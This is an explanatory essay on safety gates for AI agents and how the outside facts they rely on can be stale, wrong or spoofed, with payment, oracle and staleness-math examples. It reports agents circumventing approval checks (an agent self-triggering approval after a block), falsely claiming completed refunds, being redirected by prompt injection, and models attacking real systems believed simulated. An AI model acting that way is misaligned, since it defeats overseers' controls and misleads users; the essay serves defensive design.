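# When the facts a safety gate relies on are late, wrong or spoofed

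## What a safety gate is and why it depends on outside facts

A safety gate is a program that stands between an AI agent and the systems the agent acts on. It checks each action the agent proposes against stated rules and either allows or blocks it. The agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are functions that fetch information (list the open invoices, say) or change something (send a bank transfer). Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent's loop in *Sapien*. A control program gives the model the task and the history so far. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. The control program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is done. The gate checks each tool call before the tool runs.

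Engineers put the check outside the model because they can't rely on the model to limit its own actions. A sentence hidden in a vendor's document can redirect an agent, which is called prompt injection. Agents also drift from their task or misread a result even when there is no attacker. Security engineers have long guarded ordinary programs the same way, with a component called a reference monitor. Companies already sell such checks for agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced AWS's general release of one in March 2026.

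A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads an invoice and proposes a tool call to pay Acme 4,200 euros into a particular account. The gate allows the payment only if the purchase approval still stands, the bank account is the one the company has verified for Acme, enough budget remains, and Acme is not under sanctions. This rule is easy to write, but the tool call alone doesn't show whether any of the four conditions holds. Each condition is a fact, meaning a statement about the outside world that the rule needs in order to decide.

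Every fact has a source, the system, sensor or person that first records it, such as the manager who signed the approval or the government office that publishes the sanctions list. It also has a feed, the path it takes from the source to the gate, including any copies and caches. A sanctions list might go from the government's site to a data vendor, then into a nightly file, and then into the table the gate reads.

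Policy engines, the components that evaluate the rules, generally don't collect these facts themselves. According to the documentation for Cedar, the open-source policy language in Amazon's gate, the developer's application must gather all the relevant information and supply it with each request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a sample rule that allows a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call.

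Another sample rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which it also reads from the tool call. AWS describes the outcome as predictable, which is true for a given date. But if the agent supplies the wrong date, the rule can let a late refund through while working as designed.

### The oracle problem

Smart contract developers have faced this difficulty for a decade. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers (nodes). Every node runs the program, and all of them must get the same result or they no longer agree on what the ledger contains. *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, explains why this prevents contracts from fetching outside data themselves. If a contract asked a website for the dollar price of ether, the price could change between one node's request and the next, and the nodes would compute different results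 from the same code. So a contract reads only what is already on the chain. To supply a price, someone runs an oracle, a service that fetches the price from outside and writes it to the chain, where every node reads the same number.

The nodes then agree on a number that none of them has checked. A program that cannot observe the world must trust whoever reports on it, and its guarantees are only as reliable as the report. This is called the oracle problem, and researchers mostly overlooked it for a long time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a count in which only 15% of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications considered the role of oracles. The same paper puts the losses from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 at over $400 million. The later theft from the crypto project KelpDAO also shows how much can be lost.

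Lending contracts are the clearest case. A borrower deposits one asset as collateral and borrows another against it. If the collateral loses value, somebody has to sell it while it still covers the debt; otherwise, as *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) explains, the lending platform is left with bad debt. This forced sale is a liquidation, and the contract permits it on the strength of one ratio, the health factor:

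$$\text{health factor} = \frac{\text{collateral amount} \times \text{reported price} \times \text{liquidation threshold}}{\text{debt}}$$

*Collateral, LTV & Health*, from the documentation of the lending system Morpho, gives the example of a loan of 150,000 USDC (a token worth about a dollar) backed by 2 cbBTC (a token that stands for bitcoin). The oracle reports a price of 100,000 USDC per cbBTC and the threshold is 86%, so the health factor is 2 × 100,000 × 0.86 / 150,000, or about 1.15. The collateral is safe while the health factor is above 1, but if it falls below 1, anyone on the network may repay debt on the borrower's behalf and take collateral of equal value plus a bonus, as *Health Factor* explains for the lending system Aave. In Morpho's example, the health factor falls below 1 when the reported price drops below about 87,200 USDC.

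The price is the only number in the formula that the contract doesn't hold itself. Morpho warns that "latency, inaccuracy, or manipulation" of that price can directly affect borrowers. If the reported price is too low, liquidators can sell off a sound loan, and if it is too high, the contract stops them from liquidating one that is already failing.

Aave's borrowers ran into the first of these on 10 March 2026, with no attacker involved. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that 34 accounts lost collateral. The operator's *Post-Mortem* traces the cause to a safety device called CAPO. Aave values the token wstETH by its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, and CAPO caps that rate so that nobody can inflate it and borrow against the inflated value. CAPO calculates the cap from a reference rate, the date of that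 rate and a maximum growth rate.

The operator's software tried to raise the reference from about 1.1572 to 1.2282, the correct value for seven days earlier. The contract allows a rise of only 3% every three days, so the reference stopped at 1.1919, but the date still moved to its new value. Growth from this low starting point gave a ceiling of about 1.1939, which was below the true rate and overrode it. The reported rate fell by 2.85%, so the liquidation rule, working as written, opened every affected loan with a health factor under 1.0288 to liquidation.

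Unlike a smart contract, an agent gate can query the purchasing system or the bank directly, because no network of nodes has to reproduce its result. Like other ordinary software, though, it still has the rest of the oracle problem. The reply is a report from somebody else's system, accurate as of some moment, and the gate has no independent way to check it. A gate that counts the payments it has released can come close to observing the remaining budget itself, provided nobody else spends from the same budget. The other three facts in the payment rule always come from outside the gate.

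### What two agent gates guarantee

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) is unusually precise about what its gate, FORGE, guarantees. FORGE records the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph of what may have influenced what. Before each action, it turns the relevant part of the graph into facts and evaluates rules over them in Datalog, a logic language from database research. A typical rule denies a protected call if no approval is present. Datalog always finishes and gives only one answer for a given set of facts, so once the rules yield a denial, the action does not run, even if someone has tricked the model into attempting it.

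The guarantee has two conditions. The first, complete mediation, is that every relevant action passes through the gate before it has any outside effect. The second, "faithful observation", is that the facts supplied to the policy accurately describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities the policy uses.

FORGE does much to meet the second condition for facts that arise inside the agent system. Its instrumentation captures events as they happen. To deal with lateness inside the system, a decision waits until the gate's copy of the graph has caught up with everything the action depends on. The gate also verifies a certificate, token or key before it accepts an identity. But the rules also use what the paper calls domain facts, such as approvals, user roles and file classifications. Palumbo and colleagues say that, for these facts, the policy "need not know *how* the facts were obtained".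 A perfect record of every tool call does not establish that a manager's approval still stands in the purchasing system.

In their experiment with a drug-safety system, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Without the gate, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries across 15 runs. With it they made none, and every run still reached the correct answer. This is strong evidence that the gate enforces its rule, but the rule accepts any confirmation from a registration tool in the same session as approval. The results would therefore have been the same if the tool had confirmed everyone.

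Two features of Datalog make the gate depend more heavily on outside facts. As Palumbo and colleagues note, a policy works on facts that are either true or false, with no built-in notion of time or uncertainty, so the fact "approval stands" doesn't include the approval's age unless the policy's author tracks timestamps by hand. Datalog also treats whatever it cannot derive as false. This helps when a rule requires an approval, because the payment waits while the approval is in transit. But when a rule denies payment to suppliers on a sanctions list, a supplier listed this morning will still be paid if the listing hasn't reached the gate.

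Sapien, the gate that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, addresses a different worry. It writes a new policy for each task, and an attacker who could influence that policy would not need to defeat it. So a separate language model writes the policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything from outside. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the invoice case, the request is "Pay my Acme invoice". The policy requires the agent to read the invoice list first, fixes the payee as Acme, and checks the proposed amount against the invoices the agent has read. This stops the agent from paying before it reads the list, paying another vendor or inventing an amount.

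The last of these checks has to consult the invoice list, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that such data may contain hostile content. They isolate the writing of the policy but not its enforcement. They argue that this doesn't harm the policy's integrity, because an attacker who plants data at run time still cannot change the criteria. That is correct, but the attacker doesn't need to change them. If someone adds a forged Acme invoice for 9,000 euros to the list, a payment of 9,000 euros to Acme will meet the existing criteria.

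Sapien's stated trust assumptions are that the model writing the policy is sound, that the request really comes from the user, that nothing bypasses the gate, and that the tools behave as documented. These assumptions can all hold while the gate relies on a false fact. For example, an invoice tool that accurately returns the contents of a database is behaving as documented even when one of the entries is fake.

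Tiffany and colleagues assumed a fully hijacked agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would reach the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a set of short office, travel and banking tasks, and 62–85% on the longer tasks of Toolathlon. These are good results for containing a hijacked agent, but they give little indication of how often a well-behaved agent would make a bad payment because of a false record, since the attacks compromise the models and not the records.

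### Late, wrong and spoofed

A gate with bad facts can err in two directions. A false allow lets through an action that the true facts would have forbidden, and a false block stops an action that they would have permitted. (A lending contract is a gate on liquidations in this sense, and the 34 Aave accounts suffered false allows.) The facts themselves can go bad in three ways. A late fact was true at its source once and has since changed. A wrong fact was never true, though nobody meant it to be false. With a spoofed fact, somebody set out to make the gate act on a falsehood. Any of the three can push the gate in either direction:

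| Fault | False allow | False block |
|---|---|---|
| Late | A manager withdraws an approval at 10:00; at 10:05 the gate's copy still shows it, and the payment goes out. | Finance tops up the budget in the morning; the gate still reads last night's balance and stops a valid invoice. |
| Wrong | A clerk mistypes Acme's account number and marks it as verified; the money goes to a stranger. | Screening software confuses Acme with a sanctioned firm of a similar name. |
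| Spoofed | A fraudster writes from Acme's hijacked mailbox and has the verified account changed to the fraudster's own. | Somebody with access to the feed inserts a fake sanctions entry, and payments to Acme stop. |

An attacker can spoof a fact without forging a message. In the hijacked-mailbox case, a real employee enters the new account in the real system, and every later step up to the gate is genuine. Price oracles have the same weakness. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes attackers who crash an asset's price with large trades on a thinly traded exchange and use the lag before the oracle updates to force liquidations. Because the trades are real, even a perfectly accurate oracle would report the price the attacker manipulated.

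The three faults can also overlap. That attack combines manipulation with lateness. In the Aave failure, two settings moved by different amounts, each within its own limits, and together produced a wrong number. A defence against one fault can also cause another. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* points out that averaging a price over time makes it harder to manipulate, but that the average may follow the market too slowly in a crash as fast as the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens.

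The company tends to find out about a false block because the unpaid supplier calls. A false allow is harder to notice because the log records all four conditions as met, and the company may learn of it only when the real Acme asks about the missing payment.

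## Listing the facts each rule needs and who can change them

The builder of a gate can start on paper by splitting each rule into the facts it needs, until each fact has a single source. "The bank account is the one the company has verified for Acme" contains two facts: a clerk verified an account for some supplier record, and the name on this invoice refers to that record. The second is easy to overlook. *Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996), a study of what data users mean by quality, mentions a manufacturer that could not retrieve all its sales to one customer because it had given that customer many different numbers. A gate in such a company might look up the wrong Acme record and find a properly verified account there.

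For each fact, the builder then writes down the source, the feed, how often the fact changes, who can write to it, and the harm if it is wrong. The table does this for the four conditions of the payment rule, with invented figures for illustration. (The match between invoice name and supplier record would get a row of its own.)

| Fact | Source | Feed | How often it changes | Who can write to it | Harm if wrong |
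|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval still stands | The manager's entry in the purchasing system | A copy, refreshed every 15 minutes | Managers withdraw about 1 approval in 50 | The manager, 2 deputies, 3 administrators | One unwanted payment of about 4,000 euros, which Acme will usually refund |
| The account is Acme's verified one | The clerk who phones Acme and records the number | The supplier table, copied hourly | Once in several years | 6 clerks, and anybody whose email convinces one of them | Every payment to Acme until somebody notices, perhaps 50,000 euros, mostly lost |
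| Enough budget remains | The finance ledger | A nightly export, less what the gate has released since | About 40 times a day | Finance staff and every system that spends from the budget | An overspend of up to 30,000 euros, which finance can correct internally |
| Acme is not under sanctions | The government office that publishes the list | A data vendor, then a nightly file, then the gate's table | The list, twice a week; Acme's own status, almost never | The office, the vendor, 4 engineers who can edit the file | A legal penalty and a payment nobody can recall |

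The account number is the most worrying row because it has the fewest restrictions on who can change it, and a wrong value can cause one of the worst losses. It rarely changes, so a builder may be tempted to copy it once and never check it again.

Some gates can't work without a list of the facts their rules need. *ActGov* (2026) describes a gate that decides from a finite set of records, drawn from the agent's history and the proposed call, instead of the full, unstructured history. Somebody has to choose those records in advance. Because the list is based on the rules, it won't reveal a hazard that no rule covers.

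### Whether a fact is good enough for the rule

Wang and Strong asked 137 data users which qualities of data came to mind, collected 179 answers, and had 355 business-school graduates rate 118 of them for importance. They reduced these to 15 dimensions, four of which are particularly useful for a gate.

Accuracy, which got the highest rating, means that the value matches the truth. Wang and Strong class it as intrinsic, meaning it doesn't depend on how the data is used. Timeliness and completeness depend on the task. Last night's budget balance is recent enough for a monthly report but too old for a gate that releases 40 payments a day. A sanctions table with only European listings may be complete for one company but dangerously incomplete for another that also pays in dollars. Wang and Strong first put completeness under accuracy, but moved it after 12 of the 18 people in a card-sorting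 exercise grouped it with relevance to the task.

Consistency, in their scheme, means that data always comes in the same form. One investment firm kept financial figures on different servers without stating the currency or unit. If a budget table lists 35,000 euros as 35, a gate that reads the figure as 35 euros will block a 4,200-euro invoice. Engineers also use "consistency" for agreement between two copies of a record, which is a separate property.

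This research was about people, who compensate for bad data. For example, a New York bank's credit-risk database was only 60% complete, so anyone who used it had to double-check its data. A safety gate won't do this unless someone programs it to.

*Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, raises similar concerns about software that decides who may open what. It uses "attribute" to mean a fact about a user, a resource or the circumstances of a request.

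They suggest grading confidence in each attribute by its origin. Self-reported values rate low, values from an authenticated source rate medium, and values from the original source, or from an authenticated source under a service agreement, rate high. A provider that passes on a value it did not verify should supply a chain of evidence leading back to whoever verified it. They also distinguish the accuracy of a value from the authority of its sender. For example, a lender can be certain that a credit score came from the credit agency and still think the score is wrong. The provider and the recipient also need to agree on what a value means, since one organisation's "Job Lead" may be another's "Task Lead". To assess currency, they ask how often the system refreshes a value against the truth, and whether the source pushes changes or the system fetches them on a schedule.

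They also suggest storing the answers next to the value. Their sample record for a man called Joe Smith includes a confidence level of 1 (self-reported), the date of the last update and the website it came from. A system could accept that record when Smith asks for public information and refuse it when he asks for something sensitive. Doing the same for the payment gate would put several columns of the table into the data, where a rule can test them. The data would then include the approval's age, which is missing from "approval stands". The grades are examples for each organisation to adapt, though, and "medium" doesn't correspond to any known error rate.

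### Write access

For agents, the most important requirement in the NIST guidance limits who can change attributes. People should not be able to alter their own security clearance, and whoever requests access to a resource, in this case the agent, must not be able to change that resource's attributes to sway the decision.

A stale balance or a mistyped account number affects good and bad payments more or less alike. If the agent can write the fact, however, an agent that has gone wrong will tend to write whatever gets its payment through. A likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, shows how much damage this does:

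$$\text{strength of the record} = \frac{P(\text{approval on record} \mid \text{manager approved})}{P(\text{approval on record} \mid \text{manager did not approve})}$$

Suppose an approval appears on record for 99% of the purchases the manager approved and, through clerical errors, for 1% of those the manager did not. The record is then 99 times as likely to appear if the manager approved the purchase as if the manager did not, which makes it strong evidence. A hijacked agent that can create the record will create it every time. For that agent's payments, the 1% rises to 100% and the ratio falls to about 1, so the record carries no information about the payments the gate is there to stop. An audit of all payments would barely show the change, because honest payments far outnumber the rest.

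Prompt injection further increases the number of people who can change a fact. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two maps of an agent system, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. An email inbox belongs on both maps because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can put instructions in it. Anyone who can email the agent may therefore be able to change any fact the agent can change. If the payment agent also has a tool for updating supplier details, perhaps added to save clerks typing, the "who can write" entry for Acme's bank account has to include anyone on the internet who can email the agent.

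A builder finds such cases by going through the agent's list of tools and marking every fact that each tool can change, directly or through somebody else. Palumbo and colleagues report an indirect case in FORGE's drug-safety experiment. When the gate blocked a query, the agent called the registration tool and tried again, so its own call started the approval.

The simplest remedy is to remove the agent's write access to supplier records. If the agent needs to edit them, the gate can hold any payment to an account the agent has changed until a clerk confirms the account number by phone.

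### Facts the gate reads, the agent reports or a model infers

A gate can look up a fact directly, for example by querying the purchasing system with its own credentials. It can use a value the agent supplies, as AWS's sample refund rule does when it reads the order date from the tool call. Or it can use a language model to infer the fact from text, such as whether a customer has agreed to a charge.

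The wording of a rule doesn't show where a condition gets its facts. FORGE lets a policy's author connect a condition to an outside database or to a classifier, and the condition reads the same either way. Palumbo and colleagues wrote customer-service policies of both kinds. Their retail rules track an order's original payment method through the results of system calls. Their airline rules extract the customer's stated reason for cancelling from the conversation, so a customer who knows which reasons qualify can type one.

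A gate that relies on an agent's own reports can receive false ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told customers with what the database contained afterwards, across 9,876 recorded runs. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent ended by announcing something that had not happened, such as a refund. These false announcements occurred in roughly one in ten of all runs in those two domains. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, the figure was 3% of failed runs. Telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so Advani does not attribute the whole gap to the independent check.

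Agents also pass on false information they receive. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order's status. In the paper's deliberately altered environments, four of six text-based agents reported nearly every run as complete, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

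The form of an agent's report can affect how often it falsely claims success. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. With ordinary instructions, the models claimed success in 22.8% of responses. When they had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, the rate fell to 0.8%. Among the first three models tested, the false claims were concentrated where the user insisted on a choice (85%) or wanted the failure hidden, and were close to zero under neutral wording. Every task included a tool failure, so the experiment can't show how often the stricter form would make an agent deny a real success.

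For a gate, the evidence field matters more than the lower error rate. If the agent has to cite a transaction number, the gate can look up the transaction and read the fact directly. However, a record or version number that the agent picks needs a separate check.

Using a second language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Advani had five models judge whether runs had succeeded, under five different prompts. The best result was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Confident closing phrases raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 points regardless of what had happened, so the agent that wrote them was, in effect, writing the inferred fact. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are far behind the best of late 2026. Today's models would probably score higher, but what an agent writes can still mislead them.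 In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its models attacking real systems during security exercises. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the worst case, because that reasoning misled them into treating the systems as simulated.

Reported and inferred facts are still useful for making a gate stricter. If the agent reports that an invoice looks odd, the gate can hold the payment, at the risk of some false blocks. But a report that everything is in order shouldn't make the gate allow an action it would otherwise block.

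### Facts nobody checks

Some facts are left out of the table because everyone assumes they don't change. The payment gate, for example, depends on being connected to the live purchasing system and not the test copy, but this fact isn't written in any rule.

Anthropic's incidents began with an assumption of this kind. The company was measuring how well its Claude models could break into computers, using exercises with fictional targets. It ran them without the safeguards that normally block attacks, which is safe only if the models can't reach anything real. The models were told in each prompt that they had no internet access, but this was false in the exercises behind all four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments. A misconfiguration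 had left the machines online, and neither company knew. The earliest known incident was in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover the problem until late July, and only because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

If someone had filled in a row for "the environment has no internet access", the gap between the source and the feed would have been hard to miss. The source was the network configuration on the partner's machines, but the feed was a sentence typed into a prompt, which would stay the same even if the network changed.

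A program inside the environment could have tried to connect to the outside before each run and cancelled the run if the connection succeeded. One attempt tests only one route, which is presumably why Anthropic lists validation of *all* internet access paths, along with live monitoring of the logs, among the checks that could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat any site it reaches as part of the simulation.

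Better wording might not have been enough. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but in September it concluded that the models had also been biased towards interpreting real systems as simulated. When researchers replayed one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A test of the network doesn't depend on what the model believes, and Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had held. The payment gate can run a simple version of that test at start-up by requesting a record that exists only in the live purchasing system, and stop if the record isn't there.

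## Deciding how old a fact may be

A fact's age is the time since it was true at its source. If the purchasing system showed an approval as valid at 10:00 and the gate relies on it at 10:12, the fact is 12 minutes old, even if it reached the gate's table a second ago. The builder gives each fact an age limit, and the gate treats anything older as stale. The limit should depend on how fast the fact changes and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Whether facts can reach the gate within that limit depends on the feed.

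### Where the delay comes from

Delay builds up in four stages. Somebody or something has to notice the event (observation), the source has to release the news (publication), a network has to carry it (transport), and every copy along the way holds the old value until its next refresh (caching).

These delays add up. Suppose the data vendor collects the sanctions list every 4 hours, sends out its file every 24, and the gate reloads its table every hour. A new listing that just misses each step takes 29 hours to reach the gate. Going by the table's timestamp, the data would still look less than an hour old, because that timestamp records the last reload. The gate can compute the true age only if every copy keeps the source's timestamp and the source's clock agrees with the gate's.

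The observation delay is the hardest to shorten because it comes before the feed begins, and a source that averages its readings over several minutes lengthens it. On 20 May 2026 an unoccupied robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. More than 2 inches of rain fell during that afternoon's rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Claims Journal reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo monitors those alerts to plan for floods. The storm also developed too quickly for the company's other internal triggers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

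The decision to keep cars on the road works like a gate that relies on the fact "the roads are passable". The absence of an alert is one piece of evidence for that fact. Waymo's copy of the alerts may have been up to date, since there was no alert to copy. Checking for alerts every second or setting a stricter age limit would not have helped.

The late alert was only part of the problem. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring, and its cars also handled visible water badly. One passenger's car got stuck three times. Earlier that month, Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could keep driving even after detecting a flooded lane.

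Two days after the Atlanta storm, Waymo paused service in four Texas cities because of the forecast, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A forecast comes earlier than an alert, but some forecast storms never flood a road, so a gate that relies on forecasts will produce more false blocks.

### Polling, pushed updates and heartbeats

Once the source has recorded a change, the gate can find out by polling (asking at regular intervals), or the source can push the change to the gate as it happens. If the gate polls every T minutes and a reading takes d minutes to arrive, it never holds a fact older than T + d minutes, as long as the polls succeed. Shorter intervals lower that limit but produce more redundant requests. A gate that polls a budget every 5 seconds sends 720 requests an hour, and if the budget changes six times an hour, nearly all of them return a figure the gate already has.

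Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared polling with pushing in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*. In their model, polling makes one fetch per interval whether or not anything has changed, while pushing sends one message, and only in intervals with a change. In their simulations, which included workloads from Meta and Twitter, the overhead of polling became prohibitive as the age limit approached zero. Their examples of data that need to be this fresh include lists of who may access what, because people expect a revoked permission to stop working immediately.

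Pushing can fail in a worse way, however. Mao and colleagues point out that if the network loses a message, the copy can stay out of date indefinitely. Without some further signal, the gate cannot distinguish an approval that a manager has withdrawn from an unchanged one.

Price oracles have a good solution to this. *Signals and Spoils* (Sevim and Torres, 2026) describes how it works in Chainlink, the oracle network that supplies Aave's prices. The oracle publishes when the price has moved from the last published value by more than a set percentage, such as 0.5%, called the deviation threshold. It also publishes when a set time, called the heartbeat, has passed without an update, even if the price is the same.

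A heartbeat makes it possible to distinguish a quiet market from a dead feed. With a one-hour heartbeat, a 50-minute-old price is normal, and if the feed is working, the true price is still within about 0.5% of it. If the price is 70 minutes old, something has probably broken.

The heartbeat also determines how long a failure can go unnoticed. If the feed dies just after an update, the gate cannot detect the failure for almost an hour, and the price can change by any amount in that time. Even when the feed is healthy, the reported price can be off by as much as the threshold, so a loan whose health factor is 1.004 at the reported price may really be at 0.999.

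Sevim and Torres collected these settings, and the actual gaps between updates, for 10 October 2025, a day of record liquidations. For the dollar price of ether on four blockchains they were:

| Blockchain | Heartbeat | Deviation threshold | Median gap | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,600 s | 0.50% | 204 s | 3,636 s |
| Base | 1,200 s | 0.15% | 62 s | 1,232 s |
| Optimism | 1,200 s | 0.15% | 44 s | 1,934 s |
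| Arbitrum | 86,400 s | 0.05% | 33 s | 600 s |

On Ethereum and Base, the longest gap exceeded the heartbeat by about half a minute. According to Chainlink's documentation, its nodes only start a new round when the heartbeat expires, and congestion can delay the result. An age limit equal to the heartbeat would therefore sometimes reject a working feed, so the limit needs a margin. On Optimism, the longest gap exceeded the heartbeat by more than 12 minutes, so a one-minute margin would not have been enough. It's better to base the margin on measured gaps than on the advertised heartbeat.

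Providers also change their settings. Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026) announced lower settings for nine feeds, including ether, from late April. A gate with the old 24-hour heartbeat written into its code would keep accepting gaps between updates that now mean the feed has failed.

An approval feed can use the same design. It doesn't need a deviation threshold, because every change to a yes-or-no fact matters. The purchasing system pushes each withdrawal at once, and every 30 seconds it sends a heartbeat containing the number of its latest change. If that number is 42 and the gate has received only 41 changes, the gate can detect the missing message and fetch it. The heartbeat has to come from the purchasing system itself, because a cache partway along the feed could keep sending heartbeats after losing its connection to the source.

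Sevim and Torres also found that people can exploit a slow feed. The oracle networks on different blockchains collect nearly the same prices at nearly the same moment but publish them at different times. In 498 liquidations on Arbitrum, the Arbitrum and Optimism feeds both eventually showed the loan as unsafe. The Optimism feed showed it first in 331 of them, by 19 seconds on average. A liquidator who watches Optimism can therefore prepare for a liquidation on Arbitrum before the feed there updates. Similarly, a supplier who hears by phone that an order is cancelled could rush an invoice through before the payment gate's copy of the approval changes.

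### How often a copy is out of date

For a fact that keeps changing, such as a budget balance, there is a formula for the share of time that a polled copy is correct. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived it while studying how often a search engine should revisit web pages. Suppose the fact changes at random at an average rate r, and each change is independent of the others (a Poisson process). The chance that nothing changes during a time t is then e^(−rt), so a copy taken at time 0 is still correct at time t with that probability. The average over the interval T until the next refresh is

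$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

If a reading takes a time d to reach the gate, it is already d old on arrival. For the copy to be correct, the source must have stayed unchanged for that time too, which multiplies the result by e^(−rd):

$$\text{share of time current} = e^{-rd}\,\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

The budget in the payment example changes about 40 times a day, or once every 10 minutes of the working day. If the gate refreshes its copy every minute and readings arrive instantly, the copy is out of date 4.8% of the time. Refreshing every 5 seconds reduces this to 0.4%. An uncorrected overnight export would match the ledger for only about 2.5% of the working day.

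A delivery delay of 30 seconds raises the first two figures to 9.5% and 5.3%, so polling twelve times as often cuts the error by less than half. When changes are rare compared with T and d, the share of time a fact is out of date is roughly r(T/2 + d). Once T/2 is well below d, polling faster achieves little, and the builder should reduce the delay instead.

An outdated copy of the ledger doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the copy shows 60,000 euros left in the budget, a 4,200-euro invoice is affordable even if the gate has missed the latest purchase. If it shows 5,000 euros, a missed purchase of more than 800 euros would make the invoice unaffordable. A gate can therefore use a copy that may be out of date while there is plenty of money left, and query the ledger directly when there isn't.

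Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random changes by visiting about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern. Company spending is probably less regular because it bunches up at the end of the month. The gate is also busiest then, so it is safer to use the rate of change from a busy hour. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov, 2016) extended the analysis to changes that don't follow a Poisson process.

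Maximising average freshness across all facts would be a mistake for a gate. Cho and Garcia-Molina looked for the best way to divide five refreshes a day among five items that change between one and five times a day. Average freshness was highest when the fastest-changing item got no refreshes, because each new copy would go out of date so quickly. That makes sense for a search engine, but a payment gate tuned this way could stop refreshing its budget figure if that figure changed fastest.

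The RED-ORACLE dataset in *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (Kamat, 2026) gives evidence on how error relates to age. It contains 164,002 readings from May to July 2026, each comparing the price of bitcoin, ether or SOL from the oracle network Pyth with the price on the exchange OKX at the same moment. The median oracle price was 2 seconds old, 21.4% of prices were at least 5 seconds old, and the oldest was 213 seconds old. Older prices had larger errors on average, with a correlation of about 0.28 between age and the size of the error.

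A correlation of 0.28 is fairly weak, since age accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the error in a straight-line fit. Kamat doesn't claim that age causes the error, and a turbulent market could both delay the updates and move the price. An age limit will therefore reject some old facts that are right and accept some recent ones that are wrong. The choice of limit also greatly affects false blocks. A 5-second limit would have rejected more than a fifth of these readings, whereas prices were more than 60 seconds old in only seven incidents, each affecting all three assets at once.

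### Revocation

Average freshness is misleading for a permission that somebody revokes once. Suppose a manager withdraws an agent's permission to make payments after six months, and the gate's copy catches up three minutes later. The copy was correct more than 99.99% of the time, but all the harm happens in those three minutes. The relevant number is how many actions the gate wrongly allows per revocation:

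$$\text{false allows per revocation} \approx a\left(\frac{T}{2} + d\right)$$

Here a is the rate of actions that depend on the permission. The revocation comes at a random point between two polls, so on average half an interval passes before the next poll, and the reading then takes d to arrive. If the agent makes 2 payments a minute, the gate polls every 5 minutes and the delay is 30 seconds, the gate wrongly allows 2 × (2.5 + 0.5) = 6 payments on average. In the worst case, when the revocation comes just after a poll, it allows 11. (If an approval covers a single invoice, the number can't exceed one.)

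This assumes the agent keeps working at its usual pace. But managers often revoke a permission because the agent has gone wrong, and a hijacked agent may make payments as fast as the bank allows.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, focuses on this dependence on speed and treats revocation across many agents as a cache coherence problem, a term from processor design. Each processor core keeps its own copies of values in memory, and when one core changes a value, the others must stop using their old copies. An agent's credential is likewise a copy of a permission held by a central authority. When the authority revokes the permission, every agent with a copy must stop using it.

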